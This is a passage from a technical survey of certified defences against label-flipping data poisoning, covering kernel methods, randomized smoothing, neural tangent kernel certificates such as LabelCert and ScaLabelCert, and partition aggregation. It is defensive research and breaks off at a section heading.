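A support vector machine uses the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. If we code the labels as −1 and 1 and leave out the constant, its score for an input x is ΣaᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x), where K measures similarity and each aᵢ lies between 0 and a limit C. Examples far on the correct side of the boundary have aᵢ = 0. Flipping one label can move the boundary and change the aᵢ of other examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the existing exact method for support vector machines as NP-hard in the worst case and practical only for a few hundred training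 examples.

Strong regularization restores linearity here too. If, for every example, C times the sum of its absolute similarities to the whole training set is below 1, then every aᵢ equals C whatever the labels are. The score is then a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights, so the defender can use the same methods as for ridge regression.

Nearest-neighbour voting passes the test without any such condition, as did the spam filter that averages the 100 most similar emails. The k nearest labels have equal weight, so the vote share is a short sum of binomial probabilities, and the defender does not need the Chernoff bound.

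Kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on similarities between examples, passes as well. Its label weights are

α = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x),

where K is now the table of similarities between training examples and k(x) lists their similarities to the test input. With a similarity that falls off with distance, the boundary can enclose one class completely. Algorithm 1 would run unchanged once the defender replaced its formula for α. What matters is therefore linearity in the labels, and linearity in the input is neither necessary nor sufficient. A defender must also choose the similarity function, k and λ without the suspect labels, as with ridge regression.

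### A network with two weights

The smallest network with more than one layer has the form f(x) = abx. Its first weight computes a feature, ax, and its second multiplies that feature by b. Take two training examples, both at x = 1, with labels y₁ and y₂ that are each 0 or 1, and write S for y₁ + y₂. Training tries to reduce the squared error

½(ab − y₁)² + ½(ab − y₂)².

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights to

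a′ = a + ηb(S − 2ab) and b′ = b + ηa(S − 2ab).

Each new weight is linear in the labels. The score at x = 1 is their product:

a′b′ = ab + η(a² + b²)(S − 2ab) + η²ab(S − 2ab)².

The last term contains S², and S² contains 2y₁y₂. A single step has therefore put the term 2η²ab·y₁y₂ into the score.

If both weights start at ½ and the step size is ½, the score after one step is 0.14 when both labels are 0, 0.39 when only one is 1, and 0.77 when both are 1. Changing y₁ from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 when y₂ is 0 and 0.375 when y₂ is 1, so no single label weight α₁ describes its effect.

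The product appears because both layers learn from the same labels. If the defender freezes a, every step for b is linear in S. This is least squares on a frozen feature, the case the 2020 method handles.

To see what the extra term does to the Chernoff calculation, write the score for noisy labels as c₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₁₂z₁z₂. The exponential of this sum is still a product:

e^(−tc₀) × e^(−tc₁z₁) × e^(−tc₂z₂) × e^(−tc₁₂z₁z₂).

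But the last factor depends on both labels, so it is not independent of the two before it, and the average of the product no longer equals the product of the averages. The defender can easily sum over all four relabellings of two labels, but when n labels all interact this way, the direct calculation again has 2ⁿ terms.

Later training steps multiply more labels together. After one step, each weight is a first-degree polynomial in S. The next step multiplies three such weights together, which gives degree 3, and the step after that gives degree 9. The score is the product of two weights, so its degree is 2, then 6, then 18. A label that is 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the powers reduce to products of different labels. Real training runs take thousands of steps, but with ten training examples, three steps are enough to produce a term that multiplies all ten labels, and the score can have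 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate terms.

If training continues until the error stops falling, however, this network's output becomes linear in the labels again, with the product ab settling at the average of the two labels. This happens because abx can represent only straight lines through the origin, and the least-squares fit among those lines is linear in the labels however training reaches it. Networks with nonlinear hidden units have no such guarantee. The sum of two such networks is generally a function that no network of the same size can represent, so the best fit need not be linear in the labels. A network large enough to fit every label exactly can usually do so in many ways, and the labels influence which one training finds.

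For a trained network, independent noise no longer lets the average factorize, but it still keeps the KL divergence a simple sum over the flipped positions, so the formulas that convert a vote share into certified flips still apply. Noise that flipped exactly 5,200 labels each time would make the flips dependent, and neither the sum nor the factorized average would hold as written, even for ridge regression.

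### The price of counting votes

Rosenfeld and colleagues give a general sampling procedure for functions whose vote share has no usable formula. For training labels, it draws N random relabellings, trains a model on each, counts the votes for x and computes a lower confidence limit on p. If that limit does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.

Even in the best case, when all N models agree, the defender can conclude only that the dissenting share is at most 1 − δ^(1/N), or roughly log(1/δ)/N, with a permitted error of δ. For 1,000 networks and 99.9% confidence, this limit is 0.69%. With that limit, the KL formula certifies 22 flips at a noise rate of 0.4 and none at 0.0001. The tight bound certifies 37 flips at the higher rate and also none at the lower one.

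The table shows how many flips the KL formula certifies when every network agrees, at 99.9% confidence for one test input. The training times assume one minute per network on a single machine.

| Networks trained | Training time | q = 0.4 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 69 days | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 million | 19 years | 78 | 3 | 0 |

Training a hundred times as many networks adds only 28 flips to the certified radius at a noise rate of 0.4, because the radius grows with the logarithm of N. Certifying 100 flips at that rate would take about 300 million unanimous networks by the KL formula and about 240,000 by the tight bound. Choosing the better formula saves far more here than it did for ridge regression, where a sharper bound on the votes took little computation.

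The defender can at least use the same networks for every test input. Wang and colleagues point this out in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, and add that the error must be divided among the inputs if all the certificates are to hold together. For 1,000 test inputs and 1,000 unanimous networks, this division lowers the radius at a noise rate of 0.4 from 22 flips to 17. Disagreement among the networks reduces the radius more. If 900 of the 1,000 vote for the winner and 100 against, the radius for a single input is 4.

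Sampling could not feasibly reproduce the 2020 result on Dogfish. To certify 23 flips at a noise rate of 0.0001, the share of dissenting votes must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵ by the KL formula, or 5 × 10⁻⁹³ by the tight bound. Counting votes to show that the share is below even the larger threshold would take more than 10⁹² networks.

Sampling therefore forces the defender towards high noise rates, where a modest margin is enough to certify several flips. But networks trained on the noisy labels are most likely to disagree at those rates.

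### Networks that memorize the noise

Deep networks can fit labels that contain no information. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones. The networks still reached zero training error but failed on test data. A network that can fit random labels can also fit every label the defender's noise has flipped.

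Memorized noise matters for the certificate if it spreads to other inputs, and Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found in *Distributional Generalization* that it does. They gave 50,000 CIFAR-10 images the labels "animal" or "object" and changed the label of each cat to "object" with probability 30%. They then trained a large image network until it fitted every label. On the test set, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) makes the similar but more general claim that the predictions of a network trained in the ordinary way follow the same distribution as the noisy labels.

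An average error rate of 30% on cats could mean that every network misclassifies the same 30% of cats as objects, or that each cat is classified as an object in 30% of training runs. Nakkiran and Bansal expected the second. They suggest that if the noise relabels 20% of dogs as cats, a given test dog should be classified as a cat in about 20% of retrainings, and their preliminary experiments supported this. However, they drew new training images for each run, while label smoothing keeps the images and redraws only the labels, so their evidence does not apply exactly to label smoothing.

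If the pattern does hold, a memorizing network has a vote share of about 1 − q, which cannot certify robustness to even one flip at any noise rate. A single flip can multiply the dissenting share by up to (1 − q)/q, raising it from q to 1 − q, which is more than one half. The black-box bound is not always pessimistic in such cases. A classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example has a vote share of exactly 1 − q, and its answer changes when that label is flipped.

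The majority vote of memorizing networks can still be correct. At a noise rate of 0.3, about 70% of them would predict the correct class, and the smoothed classifier would return it. Nakkiran and Bansal observed that ensembles of such networks come much closer to the best possible classifier than their members do. Smoothing could therefore give excellent accuracy under heavy label noise and still leave a defender unable to certify robustness to even one flipped label.

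The tight bound certifies one flip only if the dissenting share is below q/(2(1 − q)), where q is the noise rate. At a noise rate of 0.1 this limit is 5.6%, so training has to keep nearly half of the label noise from reaching the prediction. At low noise rates, certifying each additional flip multiplies the limit by about q.

Stopping training early can prevent much of the damage from noisy labels. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained identical small networks on a two-class version of MNIST with noisy labels. Networks trained for a single pass through the data approached the best possible error as the training set grew, but those trained until they fitted every label kept an error that rose with the noise, however much data they had. The same happened with a large image network that learned to tell animals from vehicles. The paper calls this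 persistent but limited damage "tempered" overfitting, as opposed to "benign" overfitting, in which the damage vanishes with enough data.

*Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports a matching result on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The experiments flipped labels with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.6 and trained a standard network, ResNet18, for 200 passes over the training data. The fully trained network did worse than the same network partway through training, and the drop was sharper at higher noise rates.

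Regularization has a similar effect on models that are linear in the labels. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a kernel method on noisy MNIST digits with penalties of different strengths. With no penalty, it fitted the noise and reproduced it on test images, and a stronger penalty prevented both. Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise attributed the small certified radii of unregularized least squares on the ones and sevens to training that was too sensitive to label noise. Agreement among the voters is therefore separate from linearity. Copying the nearest neighbour's label certifies nothing even though it is linear, and an early-stopped network may have a wide margin without being linear.

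Theoretical results differ on how much flipped labels harm networks that fit every label. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that the damage is tempered for networks with binary weights that fit flipped labels exactly. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) finds that overfitting becomes gradually more benign as the number of input dimensions rises. Neither result is enough for a certificate, because both concern average error. With an average error of 1%, the trained networks could still agree almost unanimously on most inputs and split evenly on a few, and a certificate requires a limit on the disagreement for each input.

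Some networks may also have little robustness to certify. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a case in which one well-chosen flip lowered the accuracy of a graph convolutional network, which classifies items partly by their links to one another, by more than 17% on a reduced version of Cora-ML, a standard citation dataset. No vote-counting method could certify the affected predictions of that undefended network against even one flip.

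### Two attempts to smooth the training of real networks

In 2020, Wang and colleagues tried the direct approach by training 10,000 two-layer networks on 100 handwritten ones and sevens, with every pixel reduced to black or white. Before training each network, they changed each training pixel and label with probability 0.1, and they also added noise to the test image. Their attacker could alter the training pixels, the training labels and the test image, so the certified radius counts changed pixels and changed labels together.

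They certified 36% of 1,000 test images as correct under any two changes, at 99.9% confidence. A constant classifier would be right on about half of these images under any number of changes.

Given the number of networks and the noise rate, the largest possible radius was two changes, even if every network agreed. When all 10,000 networks agree, the upper bound on the dissenting share is 0.069% at this confidence, but certifying three changes at a noise rate of 0.1 requires a bound below 0.0686%. A higher noise rate would have allowed a larger radius, but it would also have left less information in 100 small training images.

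*RAB*, by Weber and colleagues, trains more realistic networks but defends against a different attacker. The method adds Gaussian noise to the training images and leaves the labels unchanged. Its certificate covers small changes to the images, such as a faint backdoor pattern, but not flipped labels. The paper describes protection against both as a future direction. *RAB* is still the closest test of how well retrained networks agree.

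Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 networks each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To reduce computation, they started from pre-trained weights and fine-tuned on 0.1% of MNIST (60 images), 0.1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images) and 1% of ImageNette.

The radius limits the combined length of all changes to the training images:

√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

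where δᵢ is the change to image i, σ is the noise level, and p and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. At the noise levels in the main experiments and 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote gives a radius of about 1.2 on MNIST, 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and 0.37 on ImageNette. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, so the MNIST figure covers one such pixel in the entire training set. On CIFAR-10, the radius covers a pattern of length 0.1 in up to 24 images.

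With patterns of that length, the method certified 23% to 25% of the backdoored test images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 9% to 16% on ImageNette. These percentages count only images on which the backdoor fooled an undefended network, so they cannot be compared with the certified accuracies in the 2020 label-flipping experiments. Ordinary accuracy fell by about three points or less in most cases.

The result depends heavily on agreement among the networks. They had trained on noisy images and performed poorly on clean test images, so Weber and colleagues added noise to the test image too. They computed the noise from each trained network's file, which kept the procedure deterministic after training. On ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%. They also tried differentially private training but saw no significant gain in certified accuracy.

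Levine and Feizi criticized an early version of this work for its small certificates, noting that the largest radius it reported on the 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens was equivalent to two pixels. They also objected that its guarantees have some probability of failing, which approaches zero only as the number of networks goes to infinity, and that each network has to train on a noisy copy of the whole dataset. All three objections apply to sampled label smoothing in some form, although a guarantee against a few dozen flipped labels would be more useful than one against two changed pixels.

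### What is impossible and what is out of reach

No one has proved that a smoothed deep network cannot have a deterministic certificate that takes little compute. The existing negative results are narrower. The sampling limit and the tight bound apply only to a defender who treats the networks as black boxes, and computing the exact vote share is #P-hard for ridge regression too.

Also, unless P = NP, no fast method can determine for every training program whether some relabelling would change its vote. A program could read its training labels as true-or-false values and base its vote on whether they satisfy a logical formula, so a method that worked for every program would solve the satisfiability problem. We can conclude little from this about gradient descent on photographs, since ordinary training runs may have a structure that such programs lack.

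Structures other than linearity can also make a vote computable. *RAB* includes an exact algorithm for nearest-neighbour classifiers with noise on the training images. The noise changes which examples are nearest, so the prediction is not a weighted sum of the noisy quantities. The algorithm rounds distances to a fixed number of levels and builds up the probability of each possible outcome one example at a time. It uses no sampling and took about 2.5 seconds per test input.

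Even the step from "not linear" to "train many models" is a practical judgement. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the tails of any function of independent inputs. If flipping label i changes the score by at most cᵢ, whatever the other labels are, then the probability that the noisy score falls at least s below its average is at most

exp(−2s²/Σcᵢ²).

In the two-weight network, each cᵢ is 0.375 after one step. With proven values of cᵢ for a deep network and a lower limit on its average score, a defender could bound the vote without training thousands of copies.

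A defender who had a proven limit cᵢ on how far flipping each label i can move the network's score would hardly need the vote. No set of r flips could move the score by more than the sum of the r largest cᵢ, so the ordinary network, trained once on the observed labels, would have its own certificate. The obstacle is therefore the lack of useful proven limits for trained networks. Most of the difficulty comes from the hidden layers, which change in response to the labels. In very wide networks, the hidden layers barely change during training, and with squared error the score is again nearly linear in the labels.

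## Infinitely wide networks: where predictions become linear in the labels again

In the network with two weights, products of labels appeared because both layers learned from the same labels. These products fade as a network gets wider. Replace the single hidden unit with m of them, and let the score be

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ)x / √m.

The starting weights have random signs, so most of the products aⱼbⱼ cancel, and dividing by √m keeps the initial score at about the same size for any m. Take the same two training examples at x = 1, write S for the sum of their labels, and write F for the initial score at x = 1. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights to

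aⱼ′ = aⱼ + ηbⱼ(S − 2F)/√m and bⱼ′ = bⱼ + ηaⱼ(S − 2F)/√m,

and the score to

F′ = F + ηA(S − 2F) + η²F(S − 2F)²/m,

where A is the average of aⱼ² + bⱼ² over the hidden units. The middle term is linear in the labels and keeps its size, because m tiny changes add up. The last term contains the product y₁y₂ and shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

With one hidden unit, both weights at ½ and a step size of ½, changing y₁ from 0 to 1 added 0.25 to the score when y₂ was 0 and 0.375 when y₂ was 1. With 10,000 units, weights of ½ or −½ and the same initial score, the same change adds 0.25 when y₂ is 0 and 0.2500125 when y₂ is 1, so y₁ again has a nearly fixed weight in the score.

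### The neural tangent kernel

The same thing happens in much more general networks. The gradient of a network's score at x lists how fast the score changes as each weight changes. We can treat this list as a set of features of x, with one feature per weight. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the dot product of two such lists:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

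It measures how far a small training step on x′ moves the score at x. In the example above, Θ(x, x′) is Axx′.

While the weights stay close to their starting values, the score is approximately its initial value plus the dot product of the gradient features with the change in the weights. In *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe the network in this regime as linear in its gradient features. In a narrow network, those features change during training and come to depend on the labels. As the width grows, each weight moves less, and in the limit the kernel stays at its initial value. That value also stops depending on the random starting weights and becomes a fixed function of the two inputs, determined by the architecture.

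For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the limiting kernel has a short formula. For two inputs of equal length, the kernel's value is largest when they point in the same direction, falls to about 16% of that maximum when they are at right angles, and reaches zero when they are opposite. Unlike a linear classifier on the same inputs, a classifier based on this kernel can have a curved boundary between the classes.

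### Squared error gives kernel ridge regression

Suppose we train such a network on squared error, with steps so small that training is effectively continuous. Each training example pulls the score at x in proportion to its own remaining error and its similarity to x. Chen and colleagues add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights in the output layer. The score is proportional to those weights, so shrinking them at rate λ shrinks the score at the same rate. Altogether,

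df(x)/dt = −λf(x) + Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))Θ(xᵢ, x).

Training ends when the right-hand side is zero for every x. Solving for the score at a test input then gives kernel ridge regression, with the NTK as the measure of similarity. The kernel doesn't depend on the labels, so the prediction is again a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights, and a defender can find the exact radius by sorting.

The prediction is also linear in the labels if training stops early, as long as the defender fixes the stopping time in advance. The equation above is linear in the scores, and the labels enter only as constants. At any time t, the score is therefore a weighted sum of the labels plus a constant from the initial score, which label flips cannot change.

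This result depends on the loss as well as the width. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the basic idea of NTK theory as approximating the training of a wide network by a convex problem. Convexity is enough to make training predictable, but the solution can still be nonlinear in the labels. Chen and colleagues showed that a wide network trained with a penalized logistic loss becomes kernel logistic regression, in which the effect of one label depends on the others. Infinite width removes the interaction between labels caused by the hidden layers, but not any caused by the loss.

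### An exact certificate for a few hundred labels

Sabanayagam and colleagues built their certificate, LabelCert, on a loss of this less convenient type. With labels coded as −1 and 1, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yf(x)). It is zero for an example whose score is at least 1 on the correct side. Chen and colleagues had shown that an infinitely wide network trained on this loss, with a penalty on its output weights, becomes a support vector machine with the NTK as its similarity function. Its score is

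ΣdᵢyᵢΘ(xᵢ, x),

where the dual variables dᵢ lie between 0 and a limit C. A smaller C means stronger regularization.

An attacker chooses labels to push this score across zero, but training then chooses the dual variables in response to those labels. The attack is therefore a two-level problem, with a complete training problem inside it for every candidate set of labels. LabelCert removes the inner level by writing down the conditions that a trained support vector machine has to satisfy:

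- dᵢ = 0 if yᵢf(xᵢ) is greater than 1,
- dᵢ = C if yᵢf(xᵢ) is less than 1,
- dᵢ may take any value from 0 to C if yᵢf(xᵢ) equals 1.

The training problem is convex, so any dual variables that meet these conditions solve it. The attacker's problem then becomes a single search over labels and dual variables.

The conditions still multiply unknown labels by unknown dual variables. But a label can only be −1 or 1, so a few linear inequalities can fix the product zᵢ = yᵢdᵢ exactly:

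−dᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ dᵢ and dᵢ − C(1 − yᵢ) ≤ zᵢ ≤ C(1 + yᵢ) − dᵢ.

These constraints force zᵢ to equal dᵢ when yᵢ is 1 and −dᵢ when yᵢ is −1. Similar steps handle the remaining products and the choice between the three conditions. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints but requires some variables to be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it to find the lowest score for the current prediction that r flips can produce. If that score is still positive, no attack with r flips works, and if it is negative, the solution is a successful attack.

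*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024) presents the closest earlier method, which uses the same equivalence to certify robustness to attacks on the training inputs. Those attacks change the kernel, which introduces products of two continuous unknowns. The method has to relax these products, so it gives only a lower bound on robustness. Label flips do not change the kernel, which is why LabelCert can be exact.

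The program has three yes-or-no variables for each training label and can take exponential time to solve, which limits the method to a few hundred labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore applied it to graph neural networks, which often learn from few labels when classifying items such as scientific papers. Certifying one prediction took seconds to minutes on their two-class citation datasets. The collective certificate, which finds the largest number of predictions that one set of flips can change, took 4.2 hours on average for 50 test papers and in rare cases three days.

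### How fragile the certified networks were

On a two-class version of the citation dataset Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, certified accuracy at one flip was 79.1% for APPNP, which spreads its predictions along the links, 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another graph network, and 22.7% for a network that ignored the links. Because the certificate is exact, the low figures are due to successful attacks that exist, and a better proof could not raise them. On the six-class Citeseer dataset, with 120 labelled papers, a standard graph convolutional network was 66% accurate without an attack, but its certified accuracy was 10.7% at one flip and zero at two.

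The ranking of the architectures varied across datasets. Networks with linear activations were at least as robust as those with ReLU. Adding layers to networks with skip connections, which let information bypass a layer, made little difference or reduced robustness.

The collective certificate gave a more surprising result. The table shows the share of the graph convolutional network's test predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under the most damaging single set of label flips on the two-class Cora-ML data.

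| Labels flipped, out of 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions unchanged | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 8.4% |

Robustness falls steeply, then stays nearly flat from four to six flips. The sample-wise certificate shows no plateau, because at four flips an attacker who can choose a separate attack for each paper can change every prediction. Sabanayagam and colleagues saw plateaus on all their datasets, though not for every architecture, and could not explain them. The links between papers cannot be the whole cause, because a network that ignored the links also showed a plateau on synthetic data.

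One possible explanation is that a few flips are enough to push every prediction into the same class. Predictions already in that class do not change, so the attacker would choose the class with fewer predictions. Changing the predictions in both classes would mean reversing the classifier, which takes many more flips. This would fit a plateau a little below 50%, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

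In their experiments, Sabanayagam and colleagues chose C by cross-validation, which uses the training labels. The certificate treats C as fixed, so it does not cover an attack that changes the selected value. The formula for λ in the 2020 experiments had the same problem.

### Regularization strong enough for sorting

Mohgaonkar and colleagues removed the expensive search with a method called ScaLabelCert. It relies on the strong regularization that makes a support vector machine linear in the labels, where C times the sum of each training example's absolute similarities is at most 1. No labelling can then give a training example a score above 1, so setting every dual variable to C always satisfies LabelCert's conditions. The sign of the score is then the sign of

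Σyᵢ Θ(xᵢ, x),

and a defender can find the exact radius by sorting the terms of this sum. With more than two classes, each class's score is the sum of the similarities between the test input and the training examples with that label. The defender can choose C from the inputs alone, so this version avoids the problem with cross-validation.

The required regularization is very strong. With 50,000 training images and an average similarity of 0.5, C could be at most 0.00004. At that strength, the support vector machine no longer fits the training data in the usual sense. The similarities among the training examples drop out, and the prediction becomes a vote in which each label is weighted by its example's similarity to the test input. The method therefore scales well, because on CIFAR-10 it needs only the 50,000 similarities between the training images and each test image, not the 2.5 billion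 similarities between pairs of training images.

On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues report non-trivial certified accuracy for up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. The 2020 classifier did better than chance only up to 427 flips. This comparison does not isolate the effect of any one change, because the later method computes an exact radius and also uses a different classifier and different features.

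For kernel regression, they tested a single model trained on all the data, but only for the handwritten ones and sevens, because this version needs the full table of similarities. Its certified accuracy was still close to 80% at the attack size where that of their best ensemble of separately trained models had fallen to zero.

In cross-validation on CIFAR-10, accuracy was the same for every value of C tested in the range that allows sorting, because C cancels out of the prediction there. The paper describes that accuracy as competitive with the accuracy at larger values of C, which suggests that the strong regularization did not reduce accuracy much.

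### What the CIFAR-10 network computes

Mohgaonkar and colleagues call ScaLabelCert the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks that scales to common image benchmarks. The network they certified on CIFAR-10 takes frozen SimCLR features as input and has one hidden layer with no nonlinear activation. We can work out how such a network behaves in the infinite-width limit.

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives a formula for what one hidden unit contributes to the kernel. Without an activation function or bias terms, a unit with input weights w and an output weight of 1 or −1 contributes

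(w·x)(w·x′) + x·x′.

The first part comes from training the output weight and the second from training the input weights. If the entries of w are independent and standard normal, the average of (w·x)(w·x′) is x·x′. The kernel is therefore 2x·x′, up to a constant factor that depends on how the network scales its layers. Bias terms would only add a constant.

The kernel is linear in the SimCLR features. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, so the strongly regularized classifier adds up 5,000 dot products per class and picks the class with the largest total. This is the same as averaging the features of each class and choosing the class whose average has the largest dot product with the test image's features. Given the features, a defender could implement this classifier in a few lines of code without using an infinitely wide network.

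The large radii also become easier to understand. Suppose a test image has similarity s to every training image in its own class and a lower similarity u to every image in the rival class. The gap between the two scores is 5,000(s − u). Moving one label from the first class to the second subtracts s from one score and adds it to the other, so the gap shrinks by 2s. The prediction therefore stays the same for up to about 2,500(1 − u/s) such flips, or 1,250 if u is half of s. For it to stay the same after 1,000 flips, u must be at most about 60% of s.

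The regression version of the same network is even closer to the 2020 method. With a kernel proportional to x·x′, kernel ridge regression gives the same label weights as ordinary ridge regression on the SimCLR features, once λ is rescaled. A defender could therefore certify it on all of CIFAR-10 with the smaller matrix from Algorithm 1, which has one row and column per feature, instead of the table of 2.5 billion similarities.

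The CIFAR-10 result is a better certificate for the kind of model that Rosenfeld and colleagues had already certified. The theory is more general, because sorting works just as well with the kernel of a ReLU network or a deep convolutional network. The MNIST experiments used a convolutional kernel on frozen features from RotNet, a network trained to predict how far an image has been rotated.

### From infinite to finite width

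The certificate is exact and deterministic for a defender who deploys the kernel classifier itself, but a defender who trains a real network also needs to know how far the network's score can be from the kernel's. Gosch and colleagues bound this difference by a term of order ln(w)/√w, where w is the number of units in the network's narrowest layer. The bound holds with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows.

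If the unknown constant in this bound were 1, the difference could be as large as 0.09 at a width of 10,000 and 0.014 at a width of one million. In a vote where 13,007 labels have equal weight, changing the score by 0.09 takes about 1,200 flips. If the difference were proven to be at most E, the defender could subtract E from the slack and sort as before. The certificate would then be valid but no longer exact.

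No published constant makes this possible. Sabanayagam and colleagues say their bound can't be computed directly, because the literature mostly states such results without working out the constants. Chen and colleagues' bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the kernel. It also assumes a smooth loss, so it doesn't cover the hinge loss, which has a corner.

A certificate also requires the limit to hold for every labelling the attacker could choose, whereas these results cover training on one given set of labels. This gap looks easier to close. If the chance that the limit fails for one labelling were e^(−w) at width w, then at a width of 10,000 the chance that it fails for any of the 2ⁿ labellings of the ones and sevens would still be negligible.

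Zhu's work suggests an even simpler route. It gives a computer-checked proof, with explicit constants, that gradient training of a wide two-layer network drives the training error towards zero. The theorem is stated for one list of labels, but the random event it relies on depends only on the kernel at the start of training, and the width conditions depend on the labels only through the norm of the label vector. With labels of −1 and 1, that norm is the same for every labelling, so if the event holds for one draw of the starting weights, the guarantee holds for every labelling.

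The explicit constants show how far the theory is from practice. For small synthetic datasets, the theorem requires about 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ hidden units for 16 training points and 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32. The requirement grows with the fourth power of the number of training points, even if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table, which reflects how distinct the inputs are under the kernel, stays the same. For 13,007 points, it would exceed 10²⁶ units. The theorem also covers only the training error, while a certificate concerns a test prediction.

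These widths are sufficient for the proof, but real networks may follow the kernel at much smaller widths. Chen and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 10,000 units per layer on 128 handwritten zeros and ones, and its outputs closely tracked those of the matching support vector machine. But they compared the two on only one set of labels, and the two could still disagree on a poisoned set.

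In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) calculate corrections to the infinite-width theory instead of bounding its error. Their first-order corrections match the statistics of randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. These widths are far more realistic than 10¹⁵, but the corrections describe averages over random networks, and a certificate needs an error bound for the particular network the defender trained.

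### Hidden layers that do not learn

The change that makes the predictions linear in the labels also removes much of what makes deep networks useful. In the example with 10,000 hidden units, no weight moves by more than 0.004 in the first training step, whereas the weights of the single-unit network could move by 0.375. The hidden layer's features barely change during training. Guillen and colleagues list feature learning and changes in the kernel among the important properties of training that are missing at infinite width.

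This linearity depends on how the score is scaled, as well as on width. Suppose we divide the score by m instead of √m and multiply the step size by m. Each weight then moves by ηbⱼ(S − 2F) or ηaⱼ(S − 2F), however many units there are. The hidden layer keeps learning from the labels, and the products of labels that arise over repeated steps no longer shrink as the network widens. Researchers call this the mean-field setting, and Chen and colleagues leave it to future work. An infinitely wide network of this kind learns features, so certificates based on a fixed kernel do not apply to it.

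A fixed kernel loses more accuracy on some tasks than on others. On handwritten zeros and ones, Chen and colleagues measured 99.95% accuracy for both the kernel classifier and finite networks with up to a million hidden units, but that task is too easy to reveal a difference. Zhu notes that the fixed-kernel theory is known not to describe how practical networks learn features.

The image experiments with ScaLabelCert avoid most of this loss because their features come from SimCLR and RotNet, ordinary finite networks trained without the suspect labels. With a good extractor, a fixed kernel may lose little, just as linear classifiers on current frozen features do well on common photographs. For microscope images or other data unlike the extractor's training data, a network would need to adapt its features to the labels, which the kernel cannot do because it is fixed before training.

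## Voting over disjoint parts of the data: deterministic certificates for any network

Levine and Feizi's method, partition aggregation, limits the effect of a flipped label without requiring the defender to know how a network learns. The defender splits the training data into k disjoint parts, trains one network on each part, and returns the class with the most votes. Each label belongs to only one part, so flipping it can change at most one vote. The networks can have any architecture and can learn their features from the labels.

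### From a lead in votes to a radius

When a vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The certified radius is therefore half the gap, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties. Levine and Feizi number the classes and award a tied vote to the lowest number. If the winner c has n_c votes and a rival c′ has n_c′, the radius is

r = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + [c′ < c])) / 2⌋,

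where the maximum is over all rivals and the bracket equals 1 if the rival has the lower number and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 25 networks classify an email as legitimate (class 0), spam (class 1) or newsletter (class 2). Spam gets 14 votes, legitimate 8 and newsletter 3. Ties go to the lower-numbered class, here legitimate, so the radius is (14 − (8 + 1))/2 = 2.5, rounded down to 2. Two flips can bring the vote to 12 against 10, and a third can bring it to 11 against 11, which spam loses. If legitimate had a higher number than spam, spam would win that tie and the radius would be 3.

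The defender counts all k votes, so the certificate has no chance of failure. It is also far larger than sampled smoothing allows for the same number of networks. By the KL formula, 1,000 unanimous networks trained on random relabellings certify 22 flips at a noise rate of 0.4, while 1,000 unanimous networks trained on disjoint parts certify at least 499 flips. Each label the attacker flips enters only one of the disjoint training sets, but it enters every training set under random relabelling.

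The defender could also train each network on a random sample of the data, as Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) did in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. With 1,000 networks and 100 examples per sample, they certified 91.1% of MNIST test images as correct under any changes to 100 training examples. But training on every possible sample is infeasible, so they estimated the vote shares, and their guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

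Fixed disjoint parts avoid this with little loss. Levine and Feizi give an example in which each network uses 50 of 60,000 labels and 200 labels are flipped. A random set of 50 contains a flipped label 15.4% of the time, while with disjoint parts at most 16.7% of the networks use a flipped label.

### Shared inputs and deterministic training

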